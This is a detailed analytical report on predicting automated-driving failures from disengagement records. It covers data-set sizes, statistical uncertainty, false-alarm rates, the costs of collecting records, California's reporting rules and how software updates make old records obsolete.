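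The same problem arises when the car gets into difficulty in ordinary traffic. In BMW's recording of the failed lane change, the surrounding vehicles may have behaved normally while the car's plans became more and more extreme, so DRARL might discard the record as casual. Zhou and colleagues don't report how many genuine failures their method loses in this way, and a developer would need that figure before deleting any records.

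DRARL's estimate of when the trouble began may be more useful for a failure predictor than its decisions about which records to discard. Zhou and colleagues retrained their policy on about 5% of the rebuilt cases in two types of scenario, then tested it on all of them.

| Training method | Pass rate, person rushing across | Pass rate, sudden cut-in |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Direct replay of the recordings | 55% | 58% |
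| DRARL with a random starting moment | 49% | 50% |
| DRARL with the detected starting moment | 82% | 81% |

The last two methods differ only in when the reason for the takeover is assumed to have begun, so the timing clearly matters. The policy hardly improved when the researchers used the moment of the takeover itself.

Kuhn labels all ten seconds before a disengagement as failure. A developer could instead label samples as failures only from the moment that DRARL identifies, which would avoid training the predictor to treat normal driving as failure. This would require the policy's past driving data, which may not be available to a developer who, like Kuhn, treats the car as a black box.

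## How many disengagements, and how much ordinary driving, are enough?

A developer planning a data set should count disengagements rather than samples. BMW's roughly 370,000 trajectory samples come from only 2,624 disengagements and the same number of success sequences. Each sequence supplies 71 samples, which Kuhn describes as "largely correlated".

A standard formula gives a rough idea of how much the samples are worth. If each of N sequences supplies m samples, and any two samples from the same sequence have a correlation of r, then

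effective number of samples = N × m / [1 + (m − 1) × r]

If r is 0, all 372,608 samples count in full. If r is 1, the 71 samples in each sequence are copies of one another, so the effective number is 5,248, or one per sequence. Kuhn doesn't report r. If we assume a value of 0.5 for illustration, each sequence counts as about two samples, and the effective number is roughly 10,000.

Disengagements can be correlated with one another too. A car that disengages at the same roadworks every weekday morning for a week adds five disengagements but probably fewer than five new situations. Takeovers by the same driver can also be correlated, because drivers have habits. In Wang and Zhou's collection from private cars, 364 drivers account for 16,446 takeovers, or about 45 each. If two takeovers by the same driver had a correlation of 0.1, the formula would reduce the 16,446 takeovers to the equivalent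 of about 3,000 independent ones.

### What other projects had to work with

Two more data sets are useful for comparison. *LaND* (Kahn, Abbeel and Levine, 2020) used a small wheeled robot's disengagements to teach it to drive along sidewalks. *BATON* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) collected video and vehicle data from private cars with Level 2 systems.

| Data set | Recorded failures | Hours or distance | Input | Result |
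| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BMW prototypes (Kuhn) | 2,624 | 14.6 hours of selected sequences | Motion, images, planned paths | 89.1% accuracy |
| Teslas (Fridman and colleagues) | 6,500 | 420 hours to train the steering network | Images, steering angle | 90.4% accuracy, without training on the failures |
| Private cars (Wang and Zhou) | 16,446 takeovers | 91 hours of 20-second clips | Images, radar, vehicle data | A model of braking, not a general failure predictor |
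| Private cars (Wang and colleagues) | 1,793 takeovers | 162.1 hours | Road and cabin video, radar, vehicle data, route | Close to the base rate without the driver's inputs |
| Sidewalk robot (Kahn and colleagues) | 1,926 | 17.4 km in 6 hours | Images, steering commands | 87.5 metres between disengagements |
| Robot arms (*SAFE*, first three simulated tests) | Roughly 30 to 100 failed runs per model | Not applicable | The model's internal activity | AUC of 0.73 to 0.93 on seen tasks |

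The results in this table are in different units, so they can't be used to work out how many failures are needed. They do show that similar numbers of failures can lead to very different results. BMW's training set had about 2,100 disengagements and *BATON* had 1,793 takeovers, but the *BATON* predictors could hardly anticipate takeovers.

Wang and colleagues tested whether models could detect the start of a takeover and whether they could predict one in advance. For detection, the models could use the driver's own inputs, and they relied largely on those. For prediction, the researchers withheld every signal of the driver's intervention and ended each sample before the intervention began. All the models then scored close to the base rate, including those that had done best at detection. Wang and colleagues conclude that the remaining signals contain little advance information and that a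 larger model wouldn't help much.

That may be right, since front-camera footage shows little sign beforehand that a driver will take over to turn into a supermarket car park. But the takeovers came from 150 drivers and 99 car models, an average of 18 takeovers per model, while BMW's disengagements all came from one company's prototypes around one city. More takeovers per model might have improved the predictions.

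A developer can get many more labels than from disengagements by comparing a driving model's predictions with what human drivers did, since any moment of human driving can then provide a label. Hecker, Dai and Van Gool (2018) did this with a camera-based model in *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving*, using the difference as a failure score. But neighbouring moments are correlated, and a model that differs from a human driver isn't necessarily wrong.

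### A robot that failed every eleven seconds

Kahn and colleagues took six hours to collect nearly as many disengagements as BMW, because their robot failed about every nine metres. A person followed it with a remote control and switched off autonomous driving whenever the robot hit an obstacle or drove into the street or a driveway, or was about to do either. The person then steered it back onto the sidewalk and switched autonomous driving back on.

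Every half metre, the robot saved a camera image, its steering command and whether autonomy was on, producing 34,800 data points. Several controllers did the driving, including the two later used for comparison. Ideally, the researchers would have used only LaND's own controller, so that all the failures came from the system they wanted to improve.

The predictor takes the current image and a series of H future steering commands. An image network processes the image, and an LSTM then processes the commands one at a time and outputs the probability of a disengagement after each. The predictor can therefore estimate the risk of commands the robot has not yet carried out, which BMW's predictor wasn't built to do.

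Only about one data point in 18 is a disengagement, so a randomly chosen training batch would contain mostly ordinary driving. Kahn and colleagues changed the training in two ways:

1. They filled half of each batch with sequences that ended in a disengagement and half with sequences that didn't. All the ordinary driving stayed in the data set, whereas Kuhn kept only as many success sequences as he had disengagements.
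2. They padded sequences that ended early. Suppose H is 8 and the disengagement comes at the third step. The other five steps get steering commands picked at random from the data set, all labelled as disengaged. This assumes that once the robot has failed, no further command will undo the failure. Without the padding, the network would get no training on the images closest to a failure.

Rebalancing doesn't create any new failures. The network sees the same 1,926 more often, which makes it easier to memorise them.

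While driving, the robot samples 8,192 sequences of commands, favours those with the lowest total probability of disengagement, carries out the first command and plans again. It averaged 87.5 metres between disengagements on 2.3 km of sidewalk that was not in the training data. A network trained to imitate good driving averaged 13.4 metres, and an earlier reinforcement learning method averaged 2.0 metres.

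LaND averaged 87.5 metres between disengagements over 2.3 km, which implies only about 26 disengagements. If they occurred independently, the true average could plausibly be from 60 to 135 metres. LaND is clearly better than the other two methods, but the test was too short to measure its average precisely.

### The missing learning curve

The direct way to find out how many failures are enough is to train the same predictor on more and more of them and plot its accuracy as a learning curve. Kuhn writes that a predictor needs "a sufficiently large amount of failures" but gives no number and no learning curve for disengagements. TUM mentions only "large quantities of data". Neither the BMW thesis nor the LaND paper contains a learning curve, though carmakers may well have drawn them for their own use.

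Comparing the three-month result of Kuhn and colleagues with the six-month results in the thesis doesn't isolate the effect of the amount of data, because the inputs and test sets also differed.

Kahn and colleagues tested LaND with two amounts of training data. They first ran the robot on 1.3 km of new sidewalk, where it averaged 101.2 metres between disengagements. They then added these recordings to the training data, trained LaND further and ran the robot on the same stretch again. The average rose to 218.3 metres, which they take as evidence that LaND keeps improving as it gathers data.

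That is a drop from about 13 disengagements to 6. Even if the robot hadn't improved, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about one time in six. The 13 new disengagements also increased the total by less than 1%. If they did double the distance, it is probably because they came from the same sidewalk where the researchers retested the robot. Distance also measures how well the robot drives rather than how well it predicts failures.

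BMW could have drawn a proper curve from the records it already had by training on 250, 500, 1,000 and 2,000 disengagements and testing each predictor on the same held-out set. Each size would need several random selections, because one set of 250 may happen to be better than another.

Suppose the AUC rises from 0.80 with 500 disengagements to 0.83 with 1,000 and 0.845 with 2,000. Each doubling adds half as much as the one before. If that pattern continued, 4,000 disengagements would bring the AUC to about 0.853, and it would never exceed 0.86, however many more were collected. The developer could then decide whether a gain of less than 0.01 justified collecting another 2,000 disengagements.

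Each input would need its own curve. The tiny motion network may stop improving fairly early. Kuhn notes that more data would allow retraining more than the last ten layers of the image network, so a curve for the ten-layer version could level off early and make additional records look less useful than they are.

### What 255 test failures can settle

Failures in the test set determine how precisely anyone can measure the result. If a predictor catches a share p of n independent test failures, the 95% interval for its true positive rate is approximately

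p ± 1.96 × √[p × (1 − p) / n]

If a model predicts 80% of Kuhn's 255 test failures, the 95% confidence interval is 80% plus or minus 4.9 points. To halve the interval, a developer needs four times as many failures.

| Test failures | 95% interval around 80% |
| --- | --- |
| 50 | ± 11.1 points |
| 100 | ± 7.8 points |
| 255 | ± 4.9 points |
| 1,000 | ± 2.5 points |
| 10,000 | ± 0.8 points |

The trajectory network was 79.6% accurate and the motion network 78.8% on the later set's test data, which has about 262 failures and 262 successes. The difference of 0.8 points amounts to about four sequences out of 524 and is smaller than the margin of about 3.5 points either way around each figure.

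Since both networks ran on the same sequences, the fairer comparison uses only the sequences that exactly one of them got right. Suppose there were 100 such sequences, and the trajectory network got 52 right and the motion network 48. The interval for the difference would be 0.8 plus or minus 3.7 percentage points, so either network could be the better one. It would take about 11,000 test sequences, half of them failures, to narrow the interval enough to exclude zero.

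The image network's lead over the motion network, 85.1% to 78.8%, is more certain. Even if the two networks never made a mistake on the same sequence, the interval for the difference would be 6.3 plus or minus 5.1 points.

These intervals are approximate. Kuhn's accuracies average many predictions per sequence, so a sequence can be partly right, which makes the true intervals somewhat narrower. Sequences from the same drive may resemble one another, which would make them wider. The standard deviation he reports beside each accuracy describes how the predictions vary over the course of the sequences, not the uncertainty from having only 524 sequences.

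### Rare failures and unfamiliar roads

A large set of disengagements can include very few examples of a particular failure. If 1% of disengagements happen at level crossings, BMW's 2,624 would include about 26 such cases, with 21 for training and perhaps three for testing. Missing all three would lower a predictor's overall true positive rate by only about one percentage point.

A developer selecting disengagements at random would need 5,000 in the test set to get 50 level-crossing failures, and even then a measured catch rate of 80% would be uncertain by 11 points either way. Searching the recordings for such scenes and scoring them separately costs far less. Even a perfect score on a small group leaves uncertainty. If a predictor catches all 20 failures of one type, its true catch rate for that type could still be as low as 86%.

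A large collection of takeover records can leave only a small usable sample when the question is specific. Of the 16,446 takeovers in Wang and Zhou's records, 6,206 remained after manual review. In 2,031 of these, the car was still closing in on the vehicle ahead when the system disengaged. Only 822 of those, or 5% of the original total, continued behind the same vehicle for at least five seconds, as the researchers' braking model required.

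In Kuhn's image-labelling test, the generic uncertainty methods did better than the failure-trained predictor on classes with few training examples. He regards this as an inherent limitation of learning from recorded failures.

The number of distinct roads needs to be counted as well. Kuhn doesn't mention keeping routes or drives together in his split. If he assigned the sequences at random, with 80% going to training, most of the difficult places would have ended up in both the training set and the test set. For a test disengagement at a junction where the cars had disengaged one other time, the chance that the other disengagement is in the training set would be 80%. With two others, the chance that at least one is in the training set would be 96%, and with three it would be 99%.

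The image network could then predict a failure by recognising the buildings at that junction. Success sequences came from random points along all the routes, so few would show the same junction without a disengagement. This leakage would help the image network more than the other two, because speed and steering rarely identify a place. It might explain some of the image network's lead.

A company planning to expand needs to know how well the predictor works in districts absent from its training data, whereas recognising known bad junctions is useful if the cars will always drive the same streets. To test performance in new districts, the developer would set aside whole districts, along with every drive through them, and count places as well as disengagements. If 260 test disengagements came from only 20 junctions, the evidence about new junctions would be closer to 20 cases than to 260, and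 the interval could extend as much as 17 points either way.

LaND's test on new sidewalks meets this standard, though it was short. Wang and colleagues provide separate splits by driver and by vehicle. Splitting by driver nearly separates the vehicles too, because only four of the 150 drivers recorded in more than one car model. But it doesn't guarantee separate roads, since the collection began with five drivers in Tampa who may well have used the same streets.

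### Nine minutes of false alarms an hour

BMW's combined predictor had a true positive rate of about 86% and a false positive rate of about 15% when predicting failures seven seconds ahead. The share of its warnings that would be correct for a driver depends on how often failures occur.

Suppose a car has one disengagement an hour, and a warning counts as correct if it comes in the ten seconds before the disengagement. The other 3,590 seconds of the hour are ordinary driving.

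correctly flagged time = 0.86 × 10 = 8.6 seconds

wrongly flagged time = 0.15 × 3,590 = 538.5 seconds, or about nine minutes

share of flagged time that is correct = 8.6 / (8.6 + 538.5) = 1.6%

A driver would see a warning for about nine minutes of every hour, and less than 2% of that time would precede a disengagement.

The false positive rate is uncertain because Kuhn measured it on only about 262 success sequences. The interval is roughly 11% to 19%, or 6 to 12 minutes of false alarms an hour. The rate might also be lower in continuous driving, where the moving average always has a full three seconds of data and so suppresses more brief false alarms than it can at the start of a sequence.

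The failure probability, P, needs a similar correction because the predictor learned from equal numbers of failures and successes. A developer multiplies the odds, P / (1 − P), by the odds of being in the ten seconds before a disengagement, here 10 / 3,590. If the original probabilities were accurate for the balanced data, a P of 70% becomes 0.6% and a P of 99% becomes 22%.

A higher threshold reduces false alarms but also misses more failures. The next table shows the share of flagged time that is correct, under the optimistic assumption that the true positive rate stays at 86%.

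| False positive rate | Falsely flagged time per hour | One disengagement per hour | One per 10 hours | One per 100 hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15% | 9 minutes | 1.6% | 0.16% | 0.02% |
| 1% | 36 seconds | 19% | 2.3% | 0.2% |
| 0.1% | 4 seconds | 71% | 19% | 2.3% |

If the driving system improves and disengages a tenth as often, the false positive rate has to fall to about a tenth to keep the same share of warnings correct. According to *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, disengagements should become less frequent as the technology develops. A predictor that is acceptable early in testing may therefore become a nuisance later, even if its error rates stay the same. By contrast, LaND's robot disengaged every eleven seconds during data collection, so a warning that it would disengage within ten seconds would almost always have been correct.

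Nine minutes of flagged time could be 54 ten-second warnings or one long warning during a trip through the city centre, and drivers would probably react to these very differently. Wang and colleagues therefore score predictors by false alarms per hour and lead time, as well as by the usual measures for individual samples.

### How much uneventful driving a test needs

BMW's later test set contains 262 ten-second success sequences, or about 44 minutes in total. That is enough to show that a false positive rate is near 15%, but not to confirm a rate low enough for everyday use. Even if a stricter threshold produced no false alarms in any of these sequences, the true rate could still be 1.1% per sequence, or about four false alarms an hour.

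Suppose the developer is willing to accept one false alarm in ten hours. If false alarms occur independently at a steady rate of r per hour, the chance of having none in T hours is

P(no false alarms) = e^(−r × T)

If a predictor raises false alarms at an average rate of r per hour, the chance that it raises none in T hours falls to 5% when r × T is about 3. For a limit of 0.1 false alarms per hour, T is about 30 hours. If the predictor raises no false alarms in that time, the developer can be 95% confident that it meets the limit.

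Many good predictors would fail that test. A predictor that averages one false alarm every 20 hours, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of getting through 30 hours without one. A longer test can allow a few false alarms and still give 95% confidence that the rate is within the limit.

| False alarms allowed | Hours of driving needed | Chance that a predictor at half the limit passes |
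| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 30 | 22% |
| 3 | 78 | 46% |
| 12 | 194 | 82% |

A developer who wants a reasonable chance of approving a good predictor should therefore plan for about 200 hours of driving. If the limit were one false alarm in 100 hours, every figure in the middle column would be ten times as large. The driving also has to be varied, because 200 hours on one commuter route would mostly measure how the predictor behaves on that route. The same assurance for snow would require about 200 hours in snow.

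Clips recorded around takeovers can't replace ordinary driving. Wang and Zhou's 91 hours consist of the ten seconds before and the ten seconds after each disengagement, so they contain no long uneventful stretches in which to count false alarms. For one analysis, the researchers went back to the full drives and picked out episodes in which the car was also closing on the vehicle ahead but the system stayed on. They matched these to the takeovers by drive and approximate starting speed, whereas BMW selected its success sequences at random, without such matching. Because matched episodes are chosen to resemble takeovers, they don't represent typical driving, and a developer still needs random or continuous driving to measure false alarms.

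Ordinary driving can also improve the predictor before the final test, for example by reducing the motion network's false alarms at low speed. The developer could run the predictor over hundreds of unused hours, add the stretches that set off false alarms to the training set, and retrain the predictor. The 200 hours for the final test would then have to be new.

None of this requires extra test drives if the company saves its recordings. At one disengagement an hour, a fleet that collects 2,624 disengagements also drives about 2,600 uneventful hours, 13 times what the final test needs. But if only 5% of those hours were in snow, the company would have about 130 hours of snow driving, too few to test the predictor in snow to the same standard.

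## What does it cost to collect the records?

A company that already tests a large fleet on public roads gets its disengagement records at little extra cost, but one that has to drive just to collect them must pay for cars and safety drivers. At some of the disengagement rates that companies reported in California for 2025, collecting the records this way could cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

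TUM promised data "with no extra effort" for a large fleet, in which central storage let every car learn from every other car's failures.

Kuhn is more cautious in his thesis. He still argues that developers need the test drives anyway, but he counts them among the method's limitations, because a team has to drive for months and experience disengagements before it can train a predictor. He had thousands of disengagements because he had access to BMW's research fleet. He writes that projects with less hardware may find it difficult to collect as much data.

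Both accounts can be right, because a company would spend some of the money on testing even without a predictor (the shared cost) and spends the rest only because of the predictor (the added cost). Driving adds to the predictor's budget only for the miles beyond those the test programme would have driven anyway.

### How far the cars have to drive

Consumer Watchdog (2026), a campaign group critical of robotaxis, calculated miles per disengagement from companies' reports to the California DMV for December 2024 to November 2025. Nuro supplies the driving technology for Uber's planned robotaxis, while Waymo and Zoox run their own robotaxis. The last two columns scale the group's figures up to 2,549 disengagements, the number Kuhn started with.

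| Company | Test miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement | Miles for 2,549 | Years at the 2025 pace |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nuro | 157,561 | 244 | 646 | 1.6 million | 10 |
| Waymo | 3,346,709 | 174 | 19,234 | 49 million | 15 |
| Zoox | 1,213,646 | 20 | 60,682 | 155 million | 127 |

The three companies together reported 438 disengagements in a year, about a sixth of what BMW collected in six months. Zoox's rate is also very uncertain because it comes from only 20 events. The true average could plausibly be between 39,000 and 99,000 miles per disengagement.

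California requires a company to drive 50,000 miles with a safety driver before it can test without one, but this doesn't help much in collecting records. Those miles would produce 77 disengagements at Nuro's rate, two or three at Waymo's, and probably one or none at Zoox's.

BMW's cars would have had to drive about 9,000 miles a day to collect 2,549 disengagements in six months at Nuro's 2025 rate. Its prototypes probably disengaged much more often than Nuro's cars, or BMW counted takeovers that a Californian company wouldn't have reported.

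Early prototypes can disengage so often that the driving needed to collect records would cost almost nothing. In reports from early 2018, Mercedes averaged 1.3 miles per disengagement, Nvidia 4.6 and Baidu 41, according to Insurance Journal (2018). At 1.3 miles each, 2,549 disengagements would take about 3,300 miles, which a single car averaging 25 mph could cover in 17 eight-hour days. However, many of those disengagements would be near-copies of one another, and the developers would presumably fix the worst faults within weeks.

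Each record takes more miles to collect as the car improves. Zoox averaged about 1,700 miles per disengagement in 2019, according to Claims Journal (2020), so 2,549 disengagements would have taken 4.3 million miles. At its 2025 rate, they would take 36 times as many. Nuro's average fell from 2,044 miles per disengagement in 2024 to 646 in 2025. Consumer Watchdog treats this drop as a sign of danger, and it may be one, but it also means Nuro drove about two-thirds fewer miles for each record.

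### What 1.6 million miles would cost

The wages, speeds and vehicle costs below are assumptions, not figures from any company's accounts.

| Assumption | Low | High |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average speed | 25 mph | 15 mph |
| People in the car | 1 | 2 |
| Cost per person per hour | $30 | $50 |
| Vehicle cost per mile | $1 | $4 |

The low vehicle cost corresponds to a $100,000 car that lasts 200,000 miles, plus 50 cents a mile for energy, maintenance and insurance. The high cost corresponds to a $400,000 car that lasts 125,000 miles, plus 80 cents a mile.

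cost per mile = people × hourly cost / speed + vehicle cost per mile

low: 1 × 30 / 25 + 1 = $2.20

high: 2 × 50 / 15 + 4 = $10.67

At 646 miles per disengagement, each record costs between about $1,420 and $6,890, and all 2,549 cost between $3.6 million and $17.6 million. At the same prices per mile, that many records would cost $108 million to $523 million with Waymo's disengagement rate, and $340 million to $1.65 billion with Zoox's. These costs are too high to justify collecting the records only to build a failure predictor.

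Official fees are a small part of the cost of collecting the records. The California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, the text of the state's new testing rules, sets a $3,600 fee for an application to test up to ten cars without a driver.

The added cost depends on how much test driving the company would do anyway. Suppose a company with Nuro's disengagement rate needs 500,000 test miles for other purposes. Those miles produce 774 disengagements at no added cost. The other 1,775 require 1.15 million more miles, which add $2.5 million to $12.2 million.

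### What the predictor adds to the bill

Even if the driving is free, someone has to save the recordings, check them and build the predictor. These estimates are also assumptions, and they cover 2,549 failure sequences and the same number of success sequences.

| Added item | Low | High |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Storage for one year | $4,000 | $190,000 |
| Review | $13,000 | $204,000 |
| Privacy | $20,000 | $200,000 |
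| Building, testing and one retraining | $150,000 | $1,200,000 |
| Total | $187,000 | $1.8 million |

The storage cost depends mostly on how much video the company keeps. If the front camera takes ten greyscale images a second, each with two million pixels at one byte per pixel, it produces 20 megabytes a second. The 5,098 ten-second sequences then fill about 1 terabyte without compression, and the 200 hours of continuous driving for a false-alarm test add 14 terabytes. At $20 per terabyte per month, storing all of this for a year costs less than $4,000.

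Storing everything that camera records over 1.6 million miles at 25 mph would take about 4,700 terabytes. The high estimate assumes the slower speed, which means more hours of recording, but it also assumes the data is compressed to a tenth of its original size. Cars with several cameras and lidar would need far more storage.

The car's motion and planned paths take up only about 2.6 kilobytes a second at four bytes per number, so a developer could keep them for the entire 1.6 million miles in 0.6 terabytes. Together they reached an AUC of 0.883 in Kuhn's test, compared with 0.956 for all three inputs, so a developer who deleted most of the video could still train a useful predictor.

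A car can save only the relevant video by holding the last 30 seconds in memory and writing them to disk when the driver takes over. The California DMV already requires test cars to do something similar for collisions. A separate mechanism must store at least 30 seconds of sensor data from before a collision in read-only form, and manufacturers must keep the data for three years. The agency may also ask for up to 30 seconds of sensor data about a takeover that followed a system failure. To be able to provide it, a company has to save three times as much as Kuhn's ten seconds, so compliance and failure prediction share part of the logging cost.

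All the recordings also need a common clock, because if a takeover were marked half a second late, the failure sequence would include the driver's braking or steering.

The low estimate for review is based on one person spending five minutes per sequence at $30 an hour. The high estimate is based on two people spending 20 minutes each per sequence at $60 an hour. Both include the success sequences, because these could contain unnoticed failures.

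Collecting disengagement records is cheap compared with labelling images, because each disengagement comes with a label, though sometimes the wrong one. Kuhn's method for predicting future segmentation errors requires labels for every frame of the training videos. The BMW sequences contain about 510,000 time steps. Labelling one image for each step, at half an hour per image and $30 an hour, would cost $7.6 million, more than twice the low estimate for the driving.

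The cost of protecting privacy is the hardest to estimate. Street recordings contain faces and number plates, so a company may have to blur them, restrict access and delete old files. California's testing rules define personal information as data about the car's end user or passengers, which leaves out pedestrians, although other laws may protect them. The records also raise privacy concerns for safety drivers. To find out whether a predictor has learned one driver's habits, the developer must know who was driving, and a manager could use the same data to rank drivers by how often they intervene.

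Engineers account for most of the added cost. The low estimate covers one engineer paid $150,000 for a year, and the high one covers four engineers paid $300,000 each. Computing should cost little by comparison, since Kuhn's motion network is tiny and he retrained only part of his image network.

In total, the added work costs $73 to $704 per disengagement, which is 5% to 9% of the full cost including the driving. "No extra effort" is therefore a slight exaggeration, even for BMW.

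### Disengagements that never reach a public report

The estimates for Nuro, Waymo and Zoox assume that each company records only the disengagements it reports, but internal logs probably contain more. The reports leave out private roads, other states, simulation and systems below Level 3, according to California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026). Companies also don't have to report disengagements from cars operating under a deployment permit.

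If Nuro logged ten disengagements for every one it reported, it would log 2,549 in about 165,000 miles, roughly a year of its testing in California. The driving would cost between $0.4 million and $1.8 million. But the additional disengagements would probably include more unnecessary takeovers, so reviewing the records would use up some of the savings.

The California DMV also warns that the reports are not designed for comparing companies. Robohub's *What do California disengagement reports tell us* (2019) calls disengagements a "messy statistic" because different teams report different things. Apple's reported rate went from 1.1 miles per disengagement in the 2018 figures, according to The Robot Report, to around 118 a year later, according to Claims Journal. A hundredfold improvement in one year is hard to believe without some change in the routes or in what Apple counted, even if its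 software improved a great deal.

The choice of routes alone can greatly change how many failures a developer records per mile. Kyle Vogt, co-founder of the robotaxi company Cruise, claimed in 2017 that a minute of testing in San Francisco was worth about an hour in the suburbs, according to The Robot Report. He had an interest in saying so, since Cruise tested mostly in San Francisco and Waymo mostly in the suburbs. Still, a developer can get more failures per mile by choosing harder streets, though the resulting predictor would have less data from easy ones.

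### What California changed in April 2026

California's new rules end the general requirement to report disengagements. Companies that test with a safety driver must instead report each takeover in response to what the rules call a "dynamic driving task performance relevant system failure". The California DMV defines this as a malfunction that prevents the automated system from reliably doing its part of the driving on a sustained basis, including when its performance is degraded.

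The California DMV argues in its *Final Statement of Reasons* that disengagement reporting "did not provide meaningful safety insights". Interested parties had asked for a rule change to avoid the burden of reporting routine deactivations that had nothing to do with safety. The agency describes the old rule as covering any deactivation of autonomous mode, including precautionary and routine ones, but the rule's text covered only deactivations after a detected failure or when safe operation required the driver to take over. Given this discrepancy, companies may well have differed on what counted too.

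The new definition leaves room for judgement as well. If a car waits correctly at a crowded intersection and a nervous driver takes over, the company has no malfunction to report. If the car starts to pull out in front of a cyclist, one company may call that degraded performance, while another may say that the system was working and the driver was being careful. Precautionary takeovers can matter, since Song and colleagues' crash reports include 19 that ended in a collision.

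One clause requires companies to report every system failure regardless of what a simulation predicts would have happened, so they can't omit a takeover because the car handled the situation in simulation.

Companies used to report once a year, but monthly reporting began on August 26, 2026, under the California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026). Companies must also report hard braking, which may reveal some failures in which nobody took over. In its February outline of the proposal, the DMV defined hard braking as braking at more than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second, with a drop in speed of at least 3 metres per second, on roads with a speed limit of 35 mph or more.

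A company could report far fewer events in 2026 than in 2025 without any change in its cars, so comparisons between the two years require care. The rules cover only what companies report to the state, so a developer can keep recording every disengagement for its own predictor.

### Why the public reports can't train a predictor

Each new report of a system failure includes the date, time, coordinates, type of cause and a description in plain language. Kuhn's networks take motion data, planned paths and camera images as input, so they could not learn from the written descriptions.

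The coordinates have four decimal places, which locates a failure to within about 11 metres from north to south. With enough reports, someone could map the places where cars fail. But a junction with five failures in 100 crossings is much more dangerous than one with five in 100,000, and a list of failures doesn't give the number of crossings. A predictor also needs examples of successful driving, which the failure reports don't contain.

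The sensor recordings that the DMV can request would be much more useful, since they may include camera footage, speed, acceleration and the system's braking and steering commands. The reporting rule gives the DMV access to these recordings but doesn't give other developers access.

Companies have good reasons to keep their recordings secret. The recordings show where a car is weak and how its planner reacts, which could help competitors and lawyers. Even a count of disengagements can hurt a company, as when Consumer Watchdog used Nuro's 244 to attack a ballot measure on liability that Uber, Nuro's partner, had filed. Releasing video of all 244 would give critics far better material.

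As a result, access to records depends on having a fleet. A car that averages 25 mph for eight hours a day, 250 days a year, covers 50,000 miles. At Nuro's disengagement rate, a company with five such cars would need more than six years to collect 2,549 disengagements, while a company with 100 would need four months. University groups usually have neither the cars nor the records unless a carmaker gives them access, as BMW did with Kuhn.

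Large companies can drive many miles and still record few disengagements. In the 2025 figures, Waymo drove 21 times as far as Nuro but reported fewer disengagements. Miles driven without a safety driver also can't produce a manual disengagement. According to California DMV's *Over 4 Million Test Miles Logged by Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders* (2025), 552,895 of the 4,498,066 test miles in the preceding year, or 12%, had no safety driver. A company like BMW in 2020, with many cars and software that still fails often, is best placed to collect the records.

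### The risk to other people on the road

Each record comes from a test car that got into trouble, or at least worried its driver, near people who never agreed to take part. Favarò and colleagues estimated one crash for every 178 disengagements, which would imply about 14 crashes in collecting 2,549 records. Most might be minor and someone else's fault, since another road user ran into the test car in 92% of the crashes Song and colleagues studied. The crash ratio is old and won't hold for every fleet, because companies count disengagements differently.

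If the company would have driven those miles anyway, collecting records for the predictor didn't cause the crashes. But if the company drives further to get more records, or leaves a known fault in place for a few more weeks because the failures are useful, any resulting crashes are due to the data collection. The benefit then goes to future customers, while pedestrians and other drivers bear the risk.

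Safety drivers who take over at the first sign of trouble prevent more crashes, but they also produce more records of situations the car would have handled. Waiting until the danger is obvious makes the labels more accurate but leaves less margin for error, since a car at 50 km/h travels 14 metres in a second. A developer should accept the less accurate labels and pay to have the records reviewed.

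Unsafe testing can also limit or end a company's collection of records. The California DMV can immediately restrict a company's testing if the testing poses an "imminent hazard", meaning a substantial likelihood of severe injury before an investigation can finish. It can reduce the size of the fleet, the area or the hours of operation.

In November 2026, the agency banned Waymo's cars from the state's freeways, using the same phrase (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). The robotaxis had driven through construction zones, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The case concerns a robotaxi service rather than supervised testing, so it provides little evidence of how dangerous test drives are. But a developer under a similar restriction could not record how its cars fail in freeway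 construction zones.

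## How long do the records stay useful as the driving system changes?

A disengagement record stays useful as long as the current software would still fail in the recorded scene, so a single update can make it obsolete. BMW's prototypes were still in development when Kuhn collected his data, so his records probably span several software versions. He appears to have drawn the training and test sequences from the same months of driving. He therefore measured the 89.1% accuracy on versions the predictor had already learned from. To find out how quickly accuracy falls as the software changes, he would need to train the predictor on the earlier drives and test it on the latest ones.

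### An update that added a failure

Updates can create failures as well as remove them. In autumn 2025, some of Waymo's robotaxis stopped for a school bus and then drove on while its red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out. Waymo explained the cause in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator. The software had long included a feature to keep the car from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated August 20 changed how the software predicted what other road users would do, and it began to treat the cars as being in the bus's way.

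Waymo's field monitoring detected the first known case on September 22. Engineers found the cause in October, and the company began installing a fix on November 5, eleven weeks after the faulty release. BMW took six months to collect its first data set, and a fault like this could appear and be fixed in less than half that time.

Training data from before August would have given a predictor no basis for flagging stopped school buses as dangerous. If the training data included the autumn's failures, the predictor might have kept flagging stopped school buses after the fix.

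### When half the failures disappear

This example uses invented numbers to show how such fixes affect a predictor's warnings. Version 1 of a driving system has ten types of failure, and a fleet records 20 of each in a month, or 200 in total. The predictor catches 80% of the failures of each type and also raises 240 false alarms. Version 2 fixes five of the ten types, and the fleet drives the same routes again with the old predictor.

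| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 2 with 50 new failures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Failures | 200 | 100 | 150 |
| Correct warnings | 160 | 80 | 85 |
| False alarms | 240 | 320 | 315 |
| Share of warnings that are correct | 40% | 20% | 21% |
| Share of failures caught | 80% | 80% | 57% |

The predictor still gives 400 warnings, because the scenes look the same as before. But 80 of the warnings that used to be correct now come in places the car handles well, so precision falls from 40% to 20%. The share of failures caught stays at 80%, so a developer who tracked only that number would miss the drop in precision.

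The last column adds 50 failures of a new type. The predictor happens to flag five of those scenes, which it also flagged when they were harmless, and misses the other 45.

Retraining restores only part of the lost precision. If the developer removes the five fixed types from the training data and the 80 outdated warnings disappear, 80 of the remaining 320 warnings are correct, or 25%. Precision stays well below 40% because there are fewer failures to find.

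### Some inputs age faster than others

Images probably stay useful longer than planned paths, because an update changes the planner but not how a junction looks. But a predictor based on images will keep flagging difficult places, which causes false alarms if the new version handles them well.

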